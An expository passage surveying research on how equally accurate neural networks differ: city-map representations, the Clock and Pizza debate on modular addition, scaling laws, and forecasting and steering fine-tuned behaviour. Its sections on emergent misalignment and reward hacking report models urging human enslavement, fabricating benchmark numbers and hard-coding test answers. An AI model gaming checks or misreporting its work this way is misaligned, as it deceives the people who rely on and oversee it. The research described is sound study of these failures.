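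Even models with nearly the same predictions may differ in what they can learn next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only under code names, so the models had to infer each city's location from the statements. Yang and Park then trained every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join two cities. The training examples used either cities in the Americas or cities elsewhere, and the test combined cities from both groups.

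The models' losses after the first stage of training were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing models by loss would not have helped, because only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 best. Testing them on examples like those used to teach the task would not have helped either, because models that failed on mixed cities did as well on such examples as models that succeeded.

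Yang and Park traced the difference to the internal map of the cities that each model had formed. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed cities from 17% to 90%, and supplying shuffled coordinates had no effect. Training two poor models to imitate the internal map of a good one raised the accuracy of both to nearly 30%, while training them to imitate its outputs did not change it. Copying internal representations also worked in two sizes of Pythia that van der Wal and colleagues had trained from several seeds. In the smaller one, accuracy on two-step questions rose from about 26% to 40%.

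The city models are tiny, and more than three quarters of them never generalised to mixed cities, so the exact spread is weak evidence about commercial systems. But the experiment identifies a cause that earlier comparisons of scores could not. Two models can agree on nearly all tested text and still store what they have learned in forms that differ greatly in how well they suit later training.

Requests to a finished model can also be underspecified, as when someone asks for a program without saying how it should treat an empty list. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence (2026)* found that repeating a vague request often fails to reveal that it is unclear, because the answers do not vary. When models attempted each vague request from one set of programming tasks ten times, all ten programs behaved indistinguishably for between 50% and 73% of the requests. In those cases, the programs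 all followed the same reading of the request, which was not necessarily the one the user had in mind.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Networks that give the same output for every possible input may still compute it in different ways. Researchers often study this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). Most of the experiments use 59 numbers instead of 12, which gives 3,481 pairs to add, few enough to check them all.

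In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned this task and described the method it used, later known as the Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that similar networks seemed to use a different method, which the paper named the Pizza.

Both methods first place the numbers on a circle. With p numbers, the number a goes to the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. For p = 12 and k = 1, each number is 30° further round than the one before. So 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0).

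The Clock adds the two angles. The network works with coordinates, so it has to multiply them according to the school formulas:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

For 8 and 6 these give 0.5 and 0.866, which is the point at 60°, the position of the number 2. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

Q(Clock) = cos(w(a + b − c))

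The score is 1 for c = 2 and lower for all the others. The nearest rivals, 1 and 3, get 0.866.

The Pizza averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.433), inside the circle in the direction of 210°. All pairs of numbers with the same sum have their midpoints on one straight line through the centre. For the sum 2, this line runs from 30° to 210°, with the midpoint of 0 and 2 on one side of the centre and the midpoint of 8 and 6 on the other. The area closest to each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices, and the network has to find which pair contains the midpoint.

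It can do so by doubling the angle of the midpoint, because twice 30° is 60° and twice 210° is 420°, which is also 60°. Absolute values are enough for a rough doubling. In a simple version that Zhong and colleagues give, a midpoint (x, y) becomes a new point with these coordinates:

first coordinate = |x| − |y|

second coordinate = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

For 8 and 6 the new point is (0.317, 0.612), at an angle of about 63°. The closest number is again 2. (Trained networks use a more elaborate approximation.) The scores are roughly:

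Q(Pizza) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is 0.866 for 8 and 6. The second is the Clock's score.

This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The numbers 1 and 7 are at 30° and 210°, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, as it is for 2 and 8 and for 3 and 9. The correct sums are 8, 10 and 0, but no later calculation can separate the pairs, because they share the same midpoint. In the formula, the first factor is zero, so every candidate scores zero. The Clock still works for these pairs because it adds the angles. For 1 and 7, it gets 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8.

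With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores that a little noise can disrupt. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so numbers far apart on one are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

### How a change of architecture seemed to switch the method

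Zhong and colleagues derived two measurements from these formulas. Gradient symmetricity compares how the scores respond to small changes in the first number's representation and in the second's. The responses should match in the Pizza, which adds the two representations, and generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the score of the correct answer depends mostly on how far apart the two numbers are, as the Pizza's formula implies, and close to 1 if the distance hardly matters.

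They applied both to two networks, one with ordinary attention and the other with attention fixed at a constant value.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The researchers concluded that the network with constant attention used the Pizza and the other used the Clock. They checked this further by isolating single circles in the constant-attention network and comparing its scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

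*The Clock and the Pizza* explains the difference by which operations each architecture makes easy. Attention can multiply two inputs, which the Clock needs. The rest of the network uses an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, which the Pizza needs.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues added a setting that changes attention gradually from constant to ordinary. Networks with a low setting showed features of the Pizza, while those above a fairly sharp threshold showed features of the Clock. The threshold was higher in wider networks. All the networks compared answered every validation question correctly, so the acceptance test could not detect the change.

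The comparison also left out most of the networks. Only about 34% of one-layer networks met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging their numbers in clean circles, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers did. Others placed the numbers along lines or on looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later.

### Whether the methods are really different

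Many researchers hope that similar networks trained on similar data work in similar ways. This universality hypothesis matters for understanding large models because, if it is true, what people learn from one network would help with the next. *The Clock and the Pizza* seemed to provide a counterexample in a simple arithmetic task.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in May 2025 that the networks share one method at a more abstract level, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The original theorem lets one split a problem about remainders into smaller ones. To find 8 + 6 (mod 12), one can divide 14 by 3, which leaves 2, and by 4, which also leaves 2. The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 in both cases is 2, so the answer is 2.

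This exact method needs a total that splits into smaller factors, such as 12, and 59 is prime. According to the researchers, each neuron instead responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. One circle narrows down the possible answers, and several circles together leave only one. The researchers proved that the number of circles needed for a clear result grows only with the logarithm of the total, and they found roughly the same growth in trained networks. When they replaced neurons with idealised waves in networks of up to four layers, across a wide range of training settings, accuracy often stayed at 100%.

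McCracken and colleagues allowed that details may differ. They compared the situation to a standard procedure for searching a network of points, which remains the same procedure even when programmers write it with different data structures. At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza could be two versions of one algorithm.

In December 2025, many of the same researchers published *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons that belonged to the same circle and studied the shape that the group's activity formed over all possible sums, rather than looking at neurons one by one. In both networks this shape was a flat disc, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions. Adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza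 does, produces a disc, but the Clock should have produced only the rim.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of numbers made each neuron respond most strongly. With both kinds of attention, these were mostly pairs of equal or nearly equal numbers, and the two distributions were very similar. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training.

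They found one architecture that formed a different shape. It keeps the two numbers' representations side by side instead of combining them at the start, and its neurons formed a torus, the surface of a ring. The researchers still count this as support for universality, because flattening the torus in a certain way produces the disc. That is mathematically correct, but it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. The flattening also loses information, because it merges opposite pairs that are distinct on the torus.

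The case against the Clock as a description of these networks is strong because it rests on the same networks that were supposed to demonstrate it. The claim that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm is less secure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a small but significant difference between the two distributions, and they rate the difference in gradient symmetricity as very strong. In networks with ordinary attention, they also found that some neurons contain a term of the kind the Clock predicts alongside the simple sum, which they interpret as attention doing a small part of the multiplication. Zhong and colleagues had therefore measured a real difference, even if they were wrong to treat it as a sign of a separate algorithm.

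The number of solutions a specification allows depends on how finely people distinguish them. Almost any two training runs end with different weights. In modular addition, the networks all give the same outputs, and their weights may implement one method or several, depending on what counts as a method. The versions of BERT gave different outputs, and that difference remains however the networks are described. A shared algorithm would make networks easier to study, but it would not guarantee that they treat unfamiliar inputs alike.

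The dispute also shows how long it can take to explain a completed network. Nanda and colleagues had supported the Clock with experiments that disabled parts of the network. The weights were public, the task had a few thousand possible inputs, and mathematicians had understood it for centuries. Even so, more than two years passed before someone showed that a published Clock network contained the Pizza's disc.

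The account is still changing. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking (2026)* proves that idealised networks built from cosine waves, square waves, or a mixture of the two all reach perfect accuracy if they are wide enough. Accuracy therefore cannot show which description is correct, so the same score allows different explanations as well as different networks. The circular arrangement of numbers has held up better than some other parts of the account. *Beyond Neural Collapse (2026)* lists seven studies that found it, although it was far from universal in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

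An engineer relying on one of these networks would need to know which account is right, because they predict different weak points. According to the Clock formula, nearly opposite numbers are no harder to add than any others. If the network uses a disc, those pairs are the first to test. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention vary widely in how much the distance between the numbers affects their scores, so the engineer would have to measure that effect in the particular trained network.

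## Predicting a network's behaviour before it is trained

Testing a finished network shows how it behaves, but by then its developers have paid for the training and may have created something harmful. Before training, they can often forecast the average loss quite accurately. Forecasting particular abilities and habits is much harder, and most methods for doing so from the training data date from 2026.

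### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Developers average this loss over a large amount of text that the model has not trained on.

A scaling law is a formula that relates this average to the size of the training run. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. A common form is:

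L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by training a series of small models and fitting the formula to their losses. The second and third terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by ten divides the matching term by a fixed factor.

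Suppose E is 1.7, α is 0.3, and there is so much data that the last term hardly matters. If a model with a billion weights has a loss of 2.5, its loss is 0.8 above the minimum, E. Each tenfold increase in size roughly halves this excess, since 10^0.3 is about 2.

| Weights | Excess over E | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 1.8 |

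Developers who have fitted the formula to small models can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive one before they pay to train it. They can also see that each further gain will cost more than the last.

A forecast from a scaling law holds only while the architecture, the mixture of data and the training method stay much the same, so a law fitted to an old training method cannot be used to predict the discovery of a better one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported that its models' loss on the company's internal code had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models. The fall became much steeper in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured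 it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi thought this possible but doubtful.

### What the average loss leaves out

A model's average loss may barely change even when the model gets much better at a rare skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a sum, and a new model gives the correct result a probability of 90% where the old model gave it 10%. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0002. A tiny improvement on every token would lower the average just as much, even if the model learned no arithmetic. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues with 80 versions of one model, the losses did not show that some versions had failed to learn a skill.

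OpenAI's models show the same gap between loss and ability. According to OpenAI, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The company writes that nobody could predict that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. It could match losses to abilities only after building the models.

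Abilities can also improve while the loss stays almost the same. thezvi points out that the loss figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI notes that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

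When people know which ability they care about, they can try to forecast it directly. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) did this for fine-tuning in *TuneAhead*. They described each planned run with 24 numbers. Fourteen concerned the data, such as how repetitive the text was, and ten came from a 100-step trial run, such as how quickly the loss fell. They fitted a predictor to earlier runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 370 others. For 95.1% of these, the forecast was within 3 percentage points of the model's actual score on a test of general knowledge. The scores were usually averages over three random seeds, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method predicts any single run.

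Forecasts of a network's score are accurate enough to help a company avoid wasting money on a poor training run, but someone has to choose which score to forecast. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. Each example paired an ordinary request for code with a program containing a security flaw that no comment or explanation mentioned. In one example, the user asked for a function to copy a file, and the program also let every user of the computer change the copy.

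The researchers expected the model to learn to write insecure code, and on new tasks it wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also changed in ways unrelated to programming. When users asked for its thoughts on AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It suggested that a user who was tired of her husband have him killed.

To measure this, Betley and colleagues asked the model eight open-ended questions many times, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers (harmful ones its developers did not intend) 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers called the effect "emergent misalignment", after the emergent capabilities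 of large models.

They trained three kinds of model for comparison:

- The first learned from similar programming tasks with secure code.
- The second learned to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them.
- The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its examples asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class.

None of these models became misaligned in the same broad way. The third comparison matters most for forecasting, because someone who inspected only the code could not have told the harmful data from the harmless. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

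Training data other than insecure code also caused misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences that GPT-4o itself had written under an instruction to be evil. They removed the instruction from the training data, but the sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data, so a tester who used only ordinary questions could have missed much of the effect.

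Betley and colleagues write that their first findings surprised even researchers in the field. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected. Judgements made before publication are better evidence than later ones, because a result often seems obvious once people know it.

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, one referee found the step from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. Another thought the result was easy to explain from earlier work, which had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. On this view, narrow training could switch off refusal everywhere. This explanation does not fit the experiment well, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused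 harmful requests, and the models trained to stop refusing did not become broadly misaligned.

The same referee had a stronger objection to the size of the effect. On a larger set of questions the researchers had fixed in advance, the rates were much lower, around 3% or less for every model then tested except GPT-4o. The experiment shows that narrow training can change behaviour broadly and unexpectedly, but the 20% figure applies to one model and eight selected questions.

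Researchers have since found part of a mechanism by examining models that had already become misaligned. According to studies that Betley and colleagues cite, training on insecure code strengthens certain patterns of internal activity, including one described as a "toxic persona", and these patterns then become active on unrelated questions.

### Forecasts from the training data

In principle, the training data and the original model contain everything needed to predict the trained network's behaviour, apart from the random choices made in training. But reading the data may not be enough. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated examples, such as a liking for a particular animal from lists of numbers.

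Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast such changes by simulating the effect of the data on a model before fine-tuning it. Their method has four steps:

1. They run the model on each training example and record its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the network, at the last token.
2. They average these lists over all the examples, separately for each layer. The average, h, is a summary of the data.
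3. They ask the model a test question and add a multiple of the summary to its internal activity, a, in every layer: a(new) = a + α × h. The number α sets how strong the simulated effect is.
4. They count how often the response shows the behaviour in question.

The weights never change. For their main test, the researchers prepared data that should make a model favour pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had checked that the examples seemed unrelated to these targets. The researchers then asked the model for its favourite animal, place or leader. The results for one model, Qwen3-14B, were uneven.

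| Target | Chosen before training | Forecast | Chosen after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted that it would choose pandas 23.2% of the time, but training raised the rate to 63.4%. Searching the data for keywords and asking GPT-4o to judge its meaning found nothing in any of these cases, so the method did detect something these checks missed.

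The forecasts depend heavily on α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result", which in their safety tests was the highest rate, not the most accurate. In one test, training on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety raised the rate of unsafe responses from 40.75% to 44.85%. The simulation gave 46.9% at α = 1 and 52.1% at α = 2, and the researchers reported 52.1%. If they always chose the highest rate, the method could never forecast a decrease, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. This may explain the failure with New York City.

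They also tried the insecure code from the emergent-misalignment experiment. Their forecasts for secure and insecure code were almost the same, at 45.05% and 44.85%. But the fine-tuned models did not show the expected difference in this test either. Secure code led to slightly more unsafe responses than insecure code, so the test cannot show whether the method would have predicted emergent misalignment.

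The method took about 450 seconds of computing on Qwen3-14B, while fine-tuning took 2,519 seconds on the panda data and 1,708 on the New York data. The method worked to some extent on three open models from two families, but it needs access to a model's internals. In the preference tests every training example carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on a larger scale. Its benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, published in September, contains more than 5,000 questions that combine 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on given data will make one kind of misbehaviour clearly more common, beyond the small shifts that harmless data cause. To find the correct answers, the researchers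 fine-tuned the models and tested them for each kind of misbehaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned option.

The forecasters were tested on the five most capable models and on data not used to build the forecasters. The main measure was the probability that a case in which the misbehaviour increased got a higher forecast than a case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that made forecasts from a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448.

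Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task. An AI agent searches the data for harmful patterns and writes a short report. A language model then rates how consistently the data push towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula, logistic regression, combines four numbers:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs,
- how consistently the data push towards it,
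- how strongly the data push towards whichever misbehaviour they encourage most,
- how often the model already misbehaves in this way.

This forecaster scored 0.801. On a test set in which half the cases showed an increase, it classified 69.7% correctly, compared with 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.0% for Fable 5, two leading models. It also beat a forecaster that was given information about how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data.

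Unlike the simulation by Wang and colleagues, this method works on models whose internals are secret. It does not require fine-tuning the model in question, but its formula is based on the results of fine-tuning twelve weaker models. The researchers tested it only on sets of about 1,000 examples and with one type of training, in which the model imitates given responses.

The formula relies almost entirely on the third number, the data's strongest push towards any misbehaviour. The forecaster therefore mainly detects data that make models worse in general, and is less useful for predicting which kind of misbehaviour will follow.

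### Forecasts from one behaviour to another

Developers often want to train a model for a particular trait, such as honesty, and need to know what else the training will change. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

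Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. They trained four open models to follow 49 of these values, one at a time and by two methods. They then put each trained model in situations where two values conflicted and measured how often it acted on each of the 66. If a model acted on a value 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the effect counted as 0.5, because training had closed half of the gap to 100%.

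To forecast these effects, the researchers had each model generate responses that supported a value and responses that opposed it. They took the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two sets as the direction for that value. If two values have similar directions, training for one should also strengthen the other.

The forecasts from internal activity had a rank correlation of up to 0.45 with the measured effects, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. No method based on similarity could score above about 0.89, because it predicts equal effects in both directions, while training for honesty may affect caution more than training for caution affects honesty.

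A correlation of 0.45 is useful for ranking possible side effects, but too low to rely on for any particular pair. The very low score for descriptions is perhaps more important, because developers write their aims as descriptions. How closely related two values look in their descriptions may be a poor guide to how strongly they affect each other in training.

The similarities between values were much the same in different models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so results from one model may help with another. Liu and colleagues also trained models on 64 sets of six values. Models trained on sets with more similar directions returned to their values better after the researchers inserted contrary messages into the conversation. This recovery had a correlation of 0.43 with the similarity of the directions and 0.12 with the similarity of the descriptions, which was not distinguishable from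 chance. Computing the directions requires access to a model's internals and some generated examples, but not the final training data.

In November, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, reported a more regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in other fields, such as home repairs. The two rates were related by a straight line after a transformation:

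Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs about 31% of the time. If the rate for medicine were 84%, the rate for home repairs would be about 54%.

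For each pair of fields, roughly the same line fitted all five models and many training settings. The researchers tested this by fitting the line to four models and using it to predict the fifth. The line typically accounted for 94% of the variation in the new field for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. One exception was a pair of fields for which the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others. For unsafe advice, lines also became flatter when the researchers trained only the last few layers, so developers who train different layers need a different line.

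These forecasts of behaviour are the most accurate among the four methods, but they come later than the others because they require the rate in the trained field, which is known only after fine-tuning. Developers then use a line fitted to results from earlier models to predict the finished model's behaviour in other fields, so they don't have to test it in every one.

### Understanding or warning

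Pragmatic understanding, in Lenhard's sense, requires both foresight and control. Scaling laws come close to this standard for average loss, since developers can use them to choose a model's size and the amount of training data. Forecasts of a network's behaviour only partly meet the requirement of foresight.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether their forecasts help people intervene, by using the forecasts to find and remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary conversations and then fine-tuning four models on the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, this worked at least as well as removing examples with a classifier that did not see the forecasts. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecaster may not have identified why the data were harmful, or the multiple-choice questions may be a poor measure of how models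 behave in conversation.

All four methods also depend on someone asking about the right behaviour. Wang and colleagues could detect a growing preference for pandas because they asked about animals. Chen and colleagues worked from a list of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, and Liu and colleagues from a list of 66 values. Before the emergent-misalignment experiment, few people would have thought to ask whether training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether data will cause any misbehaviour, which would help with unknown problems but would not identify them.

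The methods also reveal little about the learned solution itself. The forecaster with four inputs gives a probability of deception, but not how or when the model would deceive anyone. All four methods concern changes to an existing model, and none forecasts what a network will be able to do after training from random weights, where new abilities may depend on the seed.

For now, these forecasts indicate only that something is likely to change, but that can still be a reason to act. OpenAI expects its models to gain further transformative abilities when their loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that he does not know what these abilities will be and that the company may not be testing for them. He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not exceed it until they reach a specified milestone in understanding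 and monitoring AI.

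## Attempts to choose the form of the solution

Some researchers try to influence how a network solves a problem, instead of only forecasting what it will do, because a system rewarded only for results may achieve them in a way nobody intended.

### When only the result counts

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a 2016 case in which the company trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the boat went round in circles, hitting the same targets again and again. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a specification without achieving its purpose. They often call it reward hacking when the system exploits the reward or the way people measure success.

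Language models do the same with office work. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step computer jobs and recorded every command. In one job, the model had to prepare data, train a classifier on it and report the classifier's accuracy. The checking program looked only for three numbers in the report and a file with the right name. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by rewarding correct results, read the checking program, made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as putting a valid submission first because time was short.

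DeepSeek-R1-Zero took shortcuts of this kind in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but learned mainly by imitating examples. This fits the idea that rewarding results encourages reward hacking, but all of the two models' later training differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. Some models with rates near zero took more shortcuts when the tasks became harder.

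People can reduce shortcuts by closing loopholes, but only the loopholes they have thought of. When Thaman put files such as the answer key out of the models' reach, the rate of shortcuts fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of nearly 88%, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

Longer programs leave more room for unintended solutions. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set AI agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that each checked one feature, and they nearly always passed them. The researchers withheld other tests that combined the same features. The gap between the two scores, measured near the worst end of the range, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent, asked to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer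 can run, instead wrote 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

The researchers count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad because an honest programmer can also write features that fail when combined. Only cases like the compiler are clearly exploits. In both kinds of case, though, the program passed the test its makers had chosen but was not what they wanted.

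*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight coding models on twenty tasks and found attempts at reward hacking on eighteen of the tasks. More models tended to attempt it on harder tasks, which agrees with Thaman's result. Some apparent attempts were probably ordinary engineering, such as inspecting the configuration of a system the model had to repair. The paper also concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in early ones.

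### Readable models and rewarded steps

The most direct way to control the form of a solution is to allow only forms that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). In one of her examples, people chose the form, a short list of rules, and an algorithm searched for the best list for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. The list it found predicts an arrest for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula that American courts have used.

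Rudin disputes many researchers' assumption that readable models are generally less accurate. Her objection applies especially to tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and numbers of offences. She argues that a large Rashomon set of equally accurate models probably contains a simple one.

This argument is persuasive for tabular data, but less so for images and speech, where lists of rules become unmanageable. Rudin's group has also built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of stored examples, with little loss of accuracy. People can read the comparisons, but an ordinary neural network still computes them.

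Developers can reward a model for its steps as well as its result. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind compared the two approaches on school mathematics problems, using a language model with 70 billion weights. Rewarding results led to about as many correct answers as rewarding steps and needed fewer human judgements. But getting sound reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a learned reward that imitated it. In the researchers' best models, 3.4% of the correct answers came with faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier method.

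The main difficulty is the labour of judging steps, and the judges have to know what a good step looks like. They also see only the written reasoning. A model that writes out the school method of addition may be using a different one internally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

Rewards for intermediate steps can themselves be gamed. DeepMind (2020) points out that the targets in the boat-racing game CoastRunners were such rewards, and that they changed which strategy was best. Designers can avoid this by making each reward equal to the change in some fixed measure of progress. If the boat gained a point for every metre towards the finish and lost one for every metre away from it, a full circle would earn nothing.

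### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the network itself readable. They trained language models on computer code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had few connections, so the researchers could trace them.

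In Python, a piece of text must end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with. The researchers traced this skill in one model to nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to predict the matching closing mark. Across 20 simple tasks, the parts that a sparse model needed were about 16 times smaller than the parts needed by an ordinary model with the same loss.

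Another task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether it was inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. The researchers did not choose this method, and an engineer would be unlikely to. Sparsity let them read the solution and find its weak point, but only after training had produced it.

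Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They studied three skills closely, and explaining each one took about a day's work. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a more recent model, but it still has only five layers and was trained on very simple stories.

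Even in a sparse network, most weights remain unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, which they tested on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The test is also fairly modest, because a rule can predict when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes.

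### Confining a skill to chosen weights

Developers can also control where a network stores a skill, though this does not make the network readable. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method in which developers label the training data and block some of the updates each example would cause, so that mainly the chosen weights learn from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a variant that calculates all the updates normally and then cancels those to the protected weights. This disturbs the rest of training less and lets less unwanted knowledge leak into other parts of the network.

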